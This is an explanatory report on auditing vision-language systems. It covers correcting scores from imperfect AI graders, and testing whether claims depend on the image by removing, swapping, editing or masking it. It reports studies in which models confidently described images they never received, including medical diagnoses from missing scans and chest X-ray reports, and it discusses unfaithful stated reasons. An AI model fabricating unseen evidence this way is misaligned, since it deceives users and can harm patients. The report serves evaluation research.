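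The published rates also depend on how researchers chose the claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three automated graders with two people who marked claims as supported or unsupported. The graders agreed with one person on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that the first person found unsupported, an apparent specificity of 100%. However, Gemini had passed about half of that person's 101 claims and failed the other half, whereas in ordinary use a grader may pass nine claims in ten. Finding no errors among about 50 passed claims is still consistent with an error rate of up to 6%. If a grader passed 9,000 of 10,000 claims and 3% of those were really unsupported, it would miss 270 unsupported claims, and its specificity could be below 80%.

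Making a grader consistent is easier than making it accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, built a grader that extracts objects, attributes and relations from a conversation and compares them with a list of what the image contains. Its scores varied by less than 1% over three runs. When they checked the extraction step by hand, 91% of the extracted statements were correct, and the grader had found 88% of those it should have. Yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.33 with the number of hallucinations that people found, across the four models that produced the answers. The correlations for MMHal, an older grader based on GPT-4, ranged from −0.02 to 0.33, and those for CHAIR, which checks only objects, from −0.32 to 0.04. These correlations are uncertain because they rest on 50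 images per model, but none of the graders could replace human evaluators.

### Working back from the grader's score

Let θ be the true share of correct claims, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The claims that the grader passes are the correct ones that it recognises and the wrong ones that it lets through, so the share it passes is

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + (1 − q₀), and therefore

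θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as graders. If a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a raw score of 84% implies a true accuracy of (0.84 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 90%, and a raw score of 42% implies (0.42 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 20%.

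This grader's scores are too low for systems with an accuracy above 75%, too high for those below it, and correct at exactly 75%. They also understate the differences between systems, so a real difference of 70 percentage points appears as 42. The grader multiplies each real difference by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is called its informedness. If the informedness is zero, no formula can correct the score.

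For the rare class on the map, the correction gives (0.203 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5%, which is the true value. But it depends on knowing the labellers' accuracy almost perfectly. If their specificity were 0.79 and the auditor assumed 0.80, the corrected figure would be 2.2%, more than four times the true value.

In practice, the auditor has to estimate both rates from a calibration set, a set of claims that people and the grader have both marked. If the grader marks n claims in the main audit, and the calibration set contains m₁ correct and m₀ wrong claims, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

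[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

The first term comes from sampling the claims in the audit, and the other two come from estimating the grader's specificity and sensitivity. Having the grader mark millions of claims removes only the first term. The divisor then makes the remaining variance 2.8 times as large when informedness is 0.6, and 25 times as large when it is 0.2.

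Suppose the grader from the example passes 84% of 10,000 claims, and the calibration set has 100 correct and 100 wrong claims. The corrected accuracy estimate is 90%, with a margin of about ±9 points. If people had instead checked 200 random claims from the audit without using the grader, the margin would have been ±4 points.

Lee and colleagues base their 95% confidence interval on the same variance, with adjustments for small samples. They add one pass and one fail to the grader's marks on each half of the calibration set, add about two passes and two fails to its marks in the audit, and shift the centre of the interval slightly. In simulations with 1,000 graded items and 200 calibration items, these intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except where the raw score was close to the true accuracy.

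They estimate that an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 calibration labels, for the same grader and a raw score of 30%. This case is unusually easy because a raw score of 30% corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, so about half of the interval falls below zero and is cut off. Even so, their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels split evenly, and reaching 10 points takes about 360.

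The interval is narrower when the calibration set is split well. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of ten claims of each kind, followed by roughly

m₀ = m₁ (1/p − 1) √((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁))

For a raw score of 84%, this gives about 50 wrong and 150 correct claims and reduces the margin from ±9 to just under ±8 points. But someone has to check claims to find the wrong ones, and if one in ten is wrong, finding 50 takes about 500 checks. The advice therefore mainly suits auditors who already have a stock of labelled claims. People can also write false claims to use instead, but invented mistakes may be easier or harder for a grader to catch than real ones.

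Lee and colleagues also calculated when this correction gives a smaller variance than using the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and machine grading is free, the condition for a large calibration set is

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)² ≤ θ(1 − θ)

q has to be at least 85% if half of the system's claims are correct, about 93% if 90% are correct, and about 96% if 95% are correct. None of the seven graders tested on preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier test.

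The same correction works for people's labels if their error rates can be estimated from a small, more reliable set of labels. Tyukavina and colleagues describe mapmakers who use a few hundred expert labels to correct a much larger set from volunteers. In the bicycle example, the correction brings the apparent prevalence from 23% back to 20%, and a similar calculation brings recall back to 90%.

Correcting recall or overall accuracy this way requires the label errors to be independent of the system's errors. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, the labels are right 95% of the time, and every wrong label matches one of the system's mistakes. The apparent accuracy is then 95%, and a correction that assumes independent errors raises it to 100%.

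### Adding the average discrepancy

Prediction-powered inference corrects the overall score a grader produces, without calculating the grader's sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the grader passes 90% of all the claims in an audit. On a random subset, it passes 91%, while people who label the same claims without seeing the grader's marks pass 86%. The grader's pass rate on the subset is 5 points higher than theirs, so subtracting 5 points from its overall score gives an estimate of 85%. The method can also improve estimates for small groups and correct regressions.

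Survey statisticians call this the *difference estimator*. A bad grader does not bias it, but it corrects the score only towards what human labelers would have said, so their mistakes remain.

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method to AI research in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) compares the formulas and shows that the basic version is identical to an estimator that Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. The tuned version, PPI++, is the generalised regression estimator with its factor λ. The newer work adds convenient software and ways to estimate quantities other than averages. Researchers can also draw on half a century of earlier results on how to choose the claims that people label and how to check whether the grader improves the estimate.

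The margin of error depends on how much the discrepancies vary from claim to claim. If people label n of the N claims and s² is the variance of the discrepancies, the standard error is

SE = √( (1 − n/N) s² / n )

Each discrepancy is 0 if the grader and the person agree, −1 if only the grader passes the claim, and +1 if only the person does. Two graders can therefore need the same correction but differ greatly in usefulness. In the next table, people label 500 claims from a much larger set and pass 86% of them, while each grader passes 91%.

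| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the claim when people fail it | 7% of claims | 12.5% of claims |
| Fails the claim when people pass it | 2% of claims | 7.5% of claims |
| Average discrepancy | −5 points | −5 points |
| Margin from people's labels alone | ±3.0 points | ±3.0 points |
| Margin from the difference estimator | ±2.6 points | ±3.9 points |
| Margin from the tuned version | ±2.5 points | ±3.0 points |

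Grader B agrees with people on 80% of claims, but using it without tuning makes the estimate worse. It passes 91% of the claims that people pass and 89% of those they fail, so its marks are almost unrelated to theirs. Tuning sets λ to about 0.03, so grader B's marks barely affect the estimate. For grader A, λ is 0.70 and the estimate is 85.3%.

### When the grader saves labels

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for planning. If the grader marks far more claims than people do, the tuned version reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about R², the squared correlation between the grader's marks and people's. For pass-or-fail marks, this works out as

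R² = θ(1 − θ)(q₀ + q₁ − 1)² / (p(1 − p))

The table applies the formula to three imaginary graders and to rates that Cai and colleagues measured for answers without explanations.

| Grader (sensitivity / specificity) | Labels saved if 50% of claims are correct | If 90% are correct | If 95% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 99% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 95% / 95% | 81% | 61% | 45% |
| 90% / 70% | 38% | 24% | 15% |
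| Gemini 3.1 Pro (90.5% / 61.5%) | 30% | 19% | 12% |
| Average of 14 graders (76.7% / 42.4%) | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The savings shrink as the system under test improves. When few claims are wrong, a larger share of the claims the grader marks wrong are actually correct, so its marks are less useful for finding the errors. If an auditor expects 95% of claims to be correct and would need 1,000 human labels without a grader, a grader as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro was on those hard questions would reduce that to about 880. Saving about 120 labels may not be worth the trouble of setting up the grader.

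A tuned estimate should in principle never be worse than one from human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) cites this guarantee, but it applies to the best value of λ, which the auditor has to estimate. With few labels, the estimate of λ can be poor enough to make the result worse. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives an approximate lower limit for the correlation between the grader's scores and people's labels when n claims have been labelled:

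correlation > 1 / √(n/2 − 2)

The limit is about 0.35 for 20 labels, 0.21 for 50 and 0.14 for 100. Li and colleagues' grader, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.33, would barely exceed it with 50 labels. Its R² is at most 0.11, so it would save little even with many more labels. The limit was calculated for normally distributed scores, so it is only a guide for pass-or-fail marks.

### Weak graders and old labels

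The two corrections can use the same human labels, but Rogan and Gladen's formula uses them only to estimate how often the grader errs. Unlike that formula, the difference estimator uses the share of labelled claims that turned out to be correct. In a random sample, that share is already an unbiased estimate of the system's accuracy.

For this reason, the difference estimator is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's estimate when people label a random sample of the claims being audited. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that its variance is smaller for large samples unless the grader is perfect. The paper also proves that the tuned version is at least as good as any other standard method for pass-or-fail marks. In its simulations with a weak grader (sensitivity and specificity both 0.6), Rogan and Gladen's formula gave intervals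 about ten times as wide as the tuned version's.

The gap was also large on real data. Chen, Lu and colleagues used 414 to 494 human judgements of whether Claude Opus 4 or a rival chatbot had given the better answer, and treated a random 10% as labelled. The 90% intervals for Claude's share of wins were 35 to 44 points wide with the basic difference estimator, 27 to 30 with its tuned version, and 76 to 96 with Rogan and Gladen's formula.

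The advantage reverses when the labels come from an older set with a different share of correct claims. If half of the claims in the old set were correct, the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passed 60% of that set, so the average discrepancy is −10 points. If the new system is right 90% of the time, the grader passes 84% of its claims. The difference estimator gives 74%, because it subtracts 10 points where it should add 6. Rogan and Gladen's formula gives 90%, since the grader's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the true accuracy in the audit was 50% and the accuracy in the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%.

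That protection is lost if the grader's error rates also change. Suppose an auditor uses a grader with the average error rates from Cai and colleagues' study, measures those rates on answers without explanations, and then uses them to correct the score of a system that explains its answers. If 80% of the system's answers are right, the grader passes about 84%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 138%. The auditor would notice that this is impossible, but a smaller change in the rates could produce a wrong result that is believable. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for different kinds of response, such as short and long ones.

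Having people label a new random sample of the claims in the audit avoids both problems, because the difference estimator then remains unbiased even if the claims or the grader have changed since the last audit. Rogan and Gladen's formula is mainly useful when new labels are unavailable, the grader is accurate, and the auditor has good reason to think the grader's error rates are stable.

Even with fresh labels, applying one correction to several groups of claims can give misleading results. Suppose the grader passes 92% of claims about objects and 92% of claims about counts, while people would pass 90% and 80%. A single correction estimated from equal numbers of labels in each group would be −7 points, which puts both groups at 85% and hides a real difference of 10 points. Mozer shows that more labels do not reduce this bias, and recommends a separate correction for each group. The same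 problem arises when an auditor reuses one system's correction for another system.

Separate corrections need enough labels in every group. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) reduce the number needed by using labels from other groups to learn how the grader's scores relate to people's judgements. They then correct the result with the group's own labels, which prevents the bias of a shared correction. They prove that this can improve on the tuned version only if the relationship is not a straight line. A pass-or-fail grader gives only two scores, and two points always lie on a straight line, so the method cannot improve its results. It might help with a grader that scores each claim from 1 to 100.

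Mozer also warns that companies often update their models without notice. If the grader changes after marking the human-labelled sample but before marking the rest, the correction will be based on the old grader's errors, not the new one's. The auditor can prevent this by using a fixed version of the grader or by having the new version mark every claim again, including those in the sample.

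## Testing whether claims depend on the input

Suppose a company uses an AI system to check 1,000 photographs of its fire doors, and 950 of them show a closed door. A system that reports "the door is closed" every time, without using the photograph, is right 95% of the time. A system that examines each photograph and misreads one in twenty has the same accuracy, but it will find 47 or 48 of the 50 open doors, while the first system will find none.

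Recall for open doors would reveal the difference here, but it can also be high for the wrong reason. If staff prop the doors open for deliveries at eight each morning, a system could score well by reading the time stamp on the photograph, but its recall would drop if the company changed the delivery time. To test whether a claim depends on the door, an auditor has to open or close the door and ask the system again.

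### Supported or not, dependent or not

The claim "the door is closed" can fall into any of four cases.

| | The claim depends on the door | The claim does not depend on the door |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | The door is closed, and the system would have reported an open one. | The door is closed, but the system calls every fire door closed. |
| **Unsupported** | The door is slightly ajar. The system misses the gap but would have noticed a wide-open door. | The door is wide open, and the system still calls it closed. |

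Checking claims against reference labels shows whether they are correct (the rows), but not whether they depend on the input (the columns), so an ordinary audit passes both claims in the top row. Systems in the two columns also need different fixes. A sharper camera may help a system that misses a narrow gap, but it won't help one that ignores the photograph.

It is reasonable for a system to rely partly on the usual answer. A careful person who sees a blurred photograph of a fire door will also lean towards "closed". This becomes a problem when the system gives the usual answer even though the photograph clearly shows something else.

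### Four ways to change the input

| Test | What the auditor does | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Asks about the door without a photograph, or with a blank one | Whether the system notices the gap, and how often it is right anyway | A system that is right without the photograph may still use one when it has it. |
| Swap | Supplies a different photograph, in which the door is open | Whether the answer follows the photograph | Two photographs differ in many ways, so the system may be reacting to something else. |
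| Edit | Changes only the door, from closed to open | Whether the claim depends on the door | The edit may fail, look unnatural or alter other things. |
| Mask | Covers the door | Whether the claim depends on that part of the photograph | The cover is itself a clue, and the rest of the scene may give the answer away. |

Testing only with blank images can miss failures that occur with similar but wrong images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) paired each question with the right image, a blank one, and a real image of the same kind but not the one the question was about. Before extra training, ten base models treated 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images as valid evidence. Training reduced this to between 3% and 18%. It eliminated the failures on blank images, and the remaining failures involved the wrong images. The trained models also declined some questions about valid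 images.

After some swaps, the system should answer rather than decline. If the question is whether a wrist is broken and the auditor supplies another patient's wrist X-ray, the system should answer for the new X-ray. The auditor therefore needs a reference label for the new image that differs from the original image's label, because otherwise a system that ignores both images could pass.

Editing the input gives the most direct evidence about whether a single claim depends on it. *VisualFLIP* (2026) has a model plan the smallest edit that makes a different answer correct and list everything that must stay the same. The system being tested must also be able to give the new answer. In an example from *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), an edit removed the stroller that a woman was pushing. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, changed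 its answer from "stroller" to "none", which it could do only because "none" was among the options.

Automatic editors fail on some images. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images (86.6%) in its pipeline for making training data. Failures may be more common for certain kinds of claim, such as those about fine texture. If 80% of claims changed correctly after successful edits, the rate for all claims could be anywhere from 69% to 83%, depending on how the system would have responded if the failed edits had worked.

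Systems should also be tested on the unedited image, because failing on the edited image reveals little if the system also fails on the original. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) includes this check in a test that edits images to contradict expectations, for example by giving something an unusual number of parts. Models often gave the expected answer instead of what the image showed, especially on questions about counts and clothing designs.

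*Evidence-RL* (2026) points out that changing the whole image can show that a model is sensitive to the image, but not that its answer depends on the right part. Its proposed method covers the relevant region, then comparable regions elsewhere, and compares how much each change reduces the model's support for its answer.

An auditor can use the same comparison for edits. Suppose 80 of 100 claims that a door is closed change when an editor alters the image to show the door open, 12 change when the editor alters a poster on the wall instead, and five change when the auditor asks again without any edit. The five reflect the system's ordinary inconsistency, and the 12 also include its reactions to edited images in general. Subtracting the 12 from the 80 leaves about 68 claims that changed because of the door.

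A claim may depend on the image even if it stays the same when part of the image is masked. For example, a system might be able to tell that a door is closed from either the door's edge or its reflection in a polished floor. Covering only one of them would not change the claim, so the auditor has to cover both at the same time.

### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The best-known removal study is *Mirage*, by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026). They wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, bird species, number plates and floor plans, and sent them without images to leading models of late 2025. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They define a *mirage* as a model's description, without expressing doubt, of an image it never received.

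On average, the models produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions. GPT-5 wrote a report on a normal chest X-ray. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages for 90% to 100% of the questions. The companies' chat apps reported the missing image more often than the same models did through the programming interfaces used in the main test, but adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of this difference.

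GPT-5 graded each response by marking whether it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Any response that did neither counted as a mirage, even if it was merely irrelevant. Each category had only ten questions, so the rate for one category could easily be off by 30 percentage points.

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The model diagnosed diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. A patient whose upload failed without warning could therefore get an alarming diagnosis even though the model never received the image.

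They also compared the accuracy of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six existing tests with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual tests and was highest on the medical ones.

A text-only model can score well on ReXVQA, a test about chest X-rays, from the questions alone. After training on 100,000 of the test's questions with the images removed, a model with 3 billion parameters beat every frontier model on new questions from the same test and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Since this model cannot process images, many answers must be predictable from the wording of the questions and answer options. However, the result is not evidence that the frontier models exploit the same patterns.

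To find questions that a model can answer without the image, test designers often tell the model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower on three tests with this instruction than when it got the questions without any mention of the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it behaves as though it had an image. The guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have affected the scores too. Either way, designers who rely on guessing prompts will overlook some questions that don't require the image.

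### Results from system cards and later studies

Companies publish *system cards*, documents that describe the tests a model went through before release. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 includes results on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, with all the images removed. A classifier marked 9% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. OpenAI had rewarded the new model for admitting that it could not complete a task, including tasks where the image was missing.

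The 9% is far below the average of more than 60% in *Mirage*, although GPT-5 was among the models tested there. The two studies used different questions, prompts and definitions of failure. OpenAI's test also closely resembled part of the model's training, so the improvement may not carry over fully to other kinds of image. A failure rate for missing images therefore needs to be reported with the exact prompt and the kind of question.

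These rates also apply only to requests where the image is missing, which may be a small share of ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate how common a behaviour is overall. OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final response to each, and automatically labelled several kinds of deception in the new responses. It uses the estimates mainly to check that a new model is not much worse than the last one. Anthropic also tests for "input hallucinations", which include content invented from missing inputs, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

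*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of 14 models, still found mirage rates of 57% to 75%. It used a total of 19,004 questions from ten fields, with related images, unrelated images, and blank or noisy ones. The paper proposes a separate program that measures how well the image matches the question before the user sees the answer. This program sorted images into the three groups with 83.5% accuracy and reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%. It protects users when an upload fails, but it cannot detect when a system receives the right image and ignores it.

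### What a score without images means

To summarise the results on existing tests, Asadi and colleagues use a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A system that scores 80% with images and 60% without them has a mirage score of 75%. To gain 20 points, it must have answered at least 20% of the questions differently when it had the images. That share could be as high as 60%, if it got 40% of the questions right only with the image and another 20% right only without it. The mirage score therefore doesn't show that images contribute only a quarter of the system's performance, or that it ignores them three-quarters of the time.

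The ratio also doesn't show whether the system used the photograph on the questions it answered correctly both with and without it. The system may have guessed "closed" without the photograph and then, with the photograph, seen that the door was closed, as a person would.

The mirage score also depends on how easy the questions are to guess. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Guessing at random would score about 50%, so a model that guessed without the images and scored 70% with them would have a mirage score of 71% (50/70). If the test asked for written answers instead, the same model might score close to zero without the images.

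Subtracting the score without images from the score with images avoids some of these problems, because it gives the number of points the images added. The next table applies both measures to three of the tests, using Asadi and colleagues' published counts of correct answers without images. The last column gives accuracy with images after they removed the guessable questions.

| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Points gained | After removal |
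|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 28 | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 18 | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 36 | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 22 | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 17 | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 40 | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 18 | 15.4% |
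| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 19 | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 37 | 23.2% |

All three models clearly did better with the images, and Gemini 3 Pro gained about twice as many points from them as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. On the medical and microscopy tests, Gemini 3 Pro gained more points from the images than it scored without them. This conflicts with the article's statement that, on every test, every model scored more without images than it gained from them. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

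The gain in accuracy from adding the image is an average over the whole test. It can hide cases where the image made a right answer wrong, and it doesn't show which claims depended on the image. An auditor who keeps the answers given with and without the image can at least count how many changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

### Removing the questions that can be guessed

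Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on existing tests. It runs every model without images and removes each question that at least one of them answered correctly. It then compares the models on the remaining questions, with images. The filtering left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

Many of the removed questions may still require the image. The procedure removed 75% of MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions, so lucky guesses could account for many of the removals.

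More seriously, removal changes the population that the accuracy describes. In the fire door example, it would delete all 950 photographs of closed doors, because a system that always answers "closed" gets them right without looking. Only the 50 photographs of open doors would remain, and a system that calls every door open would score 100% on them, although it would be wrong about 95% of the company's photographs. Accuracy on the remaining examples is recall for the unusual cases, which is useful to know but is not the accuracy that users will experience.

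Errors in the answer key also make up a larger share of the cleaned test, since a model is unlikely to guess the wrong answer that the key lists as correct. If 5% of MicroVQA's answers were wrong and all of those questions stayed in, they would make up 22% of the cleaned test. This could be one reason for the very low scores on it, such as GPT-5.1's 15.4%, which is no better than the 20% expected from random choices among five options.

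Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores are not absolute measures and depend on which models took part. They put more weight on the rankings, which changed on two of the three tests. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, but because of only about five questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro and about ten out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM, differences that could easily be due to chance.

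A better remedy is to keep every question and add a second image for which the answer is different. VQA v2, a test from 2017, uses such pairs. A system that ignores the images gives the same answer to both and can be right about only one. Evaluators can still use the original mix of questions to estimate accuracy in ordinary use.

### Changing the question instead of the image

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, kept the images fixed and varied how much the question might reveal about the answer. They took 540 images from 21 existing tests and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Gemini based three of these on the original question or on smaller questions about the image. For the fourth, it received only the image and an instruction to write an extremely challenging question that nobody could answer without seeing the image.

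All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.3% on the original questions but 35.9% on these, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 64.6% to 31.6%. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored highest on them, at 42.0%. Singla and colleagues also tested six open models without images, four of which appear below.

| Model | Original question, with image | Original question, no image | Question from image alone, with image | Question from image alone, no image |
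|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3% | 8.7% | 42.0% | 3.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B Vision | 39.8% | 5.4% | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 3.0% |

Without images, the six models scored between 1% and 9% on every version of the questions, compared with 32% to 50% for the models in the earlier table. The question format probably explains much of the gap. The prompts in *Mirage* required the models to choose one of a few listed answers, so a guess was often right. Singla and colleagues' automated grader compared each answer with the correct one and gave no credit to a model that admitted it had no image. A low score without images could therefore mean either that the model declined to answer or that it described an imaginary image and got the answer wrong.

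Singla and colleagues' results suggest that models scored lower on the new questions mainly because those questions were harder, although the paper presents the drop as a sign that models rely on the wording. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy was 34 points lower on questions written from the image alone than on the original questions when it was given the images, but only 3 points lower without them, so it had very little successful guessing to lose. Claude also rated the new questions as much harder, at 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5 compared with 2.50 for the originals. The wording of an easier question may still help a model that does look at the image, for instance by naming the object to look for.

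Gemini also had difficulty answering the questions it wrote from the image alone. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its answers to them, compared with 12% to 22% for the other three versions. An auditor who generates test questions this way has to plan on checking all the answers.

Singla and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding correct and well-formatted answers. Its accuracy on new questions from the same set rose by 17 to 27 points. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 49% and 58%. They conclude that training can partly remove the reliance on wording, but accuracy with images would also rise if the model had become better at such questions. Testing the model on swapped or edited images, both before and after training, would help to separate the two explanations.

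### Looking for the answer inside the model

All the tests so far need a second run with a changed input. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from a model's activations whether it was using the image it was given. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text and images, and a *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from them.

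To train a probe, researchers needed examples of answers that relied on the image and answers that did not. Nobody can tell which are which from the answers alone, so the researchers ran each question with and without the image. They labelled the answer given with the image as mirage-like if the two answers agreed and used similar words, and as genuine if the model responded without the image that it could not answer. They left out all other cases.

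These labels can be wrong in the same way as the mirage score. A model may answer "closed" without a photograph and again when given a photograph of a closed door. The procedure labels this as a mirage even if the model based its second answer on the photograph.

Differences in topic could also reveal the labels, so Ben-Levi and colleagues had another model reword each question four times. They looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another to a genuine one about the same image. On such pairs, a simple probe on the main layers was right 57% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 45% to 67% of the time. It did worse than the probe for both models on all three tests, though in one case by little more than a percentage point. Without the pairing, the word-only classifier predicted the labels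 better than that probe did.

A probe on the difference between the activations with and without the image did much better, at 71% to 97%. But the run without the image also determined the label, so the probe may partly be detecting that the model declined to answer in that run. If so, it adds little to what we could learn by reading the two answers.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages occur sometimes because a model answers from the question's wording alone, and sometimes because it forms something like a false image internally. They base this on differences between tests. For example, probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the wording made the right answer less likely on average for one of the models, whereas it made the right answer more likely on the other two tests. They call this a hypothesis because they did not alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. For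 now, auditors can use probes to choose which claims to test more thoroughly, but not as a substitute for changing the input.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many systems explain their answers by pointing to something in the image, such as "the door is closed because no light shows around the frame". The explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right, so an auditor has to grade it separately. Even an explanation that describes the image correctly may have played no part in producing the answer.

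*VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) measured whether models attend to the right part of an image when they process a word about it. The study used 1,000 images with 31,433 marked regions showing the evidence for 3,011 concepts, such as colours, textures, objects and actions. It gave 26 open models a fixed caption for each image and recorded which parts of the image each model gave the most weight, or *attention*, when processing each concept. In the best case, the point with the most attention lay inside the correct region 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. The best average precision, which measures how well the whole attention map matches the region, was 31.2 out of 100, compared with 5.8 for random maps.

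The regions are imperfect references. A pipeline of automatic tools produced 13,395 of them, and when people rated 500 of the pipeline's decisions, about one rating in eight was negative. Using fixed captions makes the comparison between models fair, but the models did not make the claims in those captions. Chen and colleagues also stress that attention is only a proxy, because a model can attend to a region without using it, or use information that the attention map does not show. Models with higher scores tended to do better on three hallucination tests, with a correlation of 0.70 across 16 models, so the measure captures something relevant, but it cannot establish why a model made a particular claim.

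Editing the image can test this more directly. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) first has a model answer a question about an image and explain its answer. A second model lists the visual features cited in the explanation and writes instructions for changing them, which an image editor follows. The original model then answers and explains again. For example, if the model called a door closed because no light showed around the frame, the editor would add a strip of light. If the missing light was the real reason for the answer, the answer should change.

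Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, a model from 2024, had a consistency score of 0.435 in this test, with a margin of 0.116. In a separate comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score depended more on which model extracted the features and judged the answers than on which of two image editors made the changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), a later paper on the method, has the judge infer from the editing instructions what the new image should show. Someone therefore has to check that the edits appear in the images, or the editor's failures will be counted as the model's errors.

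Models can also lose track of the image during long explanations. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, studied three open models that write out their reasoning before answering. In an example they traced, the model's attention to the image fell almost to nothing as the reasoning went on. When they used GPT-5 to classify one model's mistakes, 55% were errors in perceiving the image and 33% were errors in logic. Showing the image again at intervals raised average accuracy by about 1.5%. Attention is a proxy here too, but the gain in accuracy is evidence that the models had been using the image too little. An auditor should therefore run dependence tests with the same amount of reasoning that users get, because a claim that depends on the image in a short answer may not do so at the end of a long one.

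## Comparing systems and repeating an assessment

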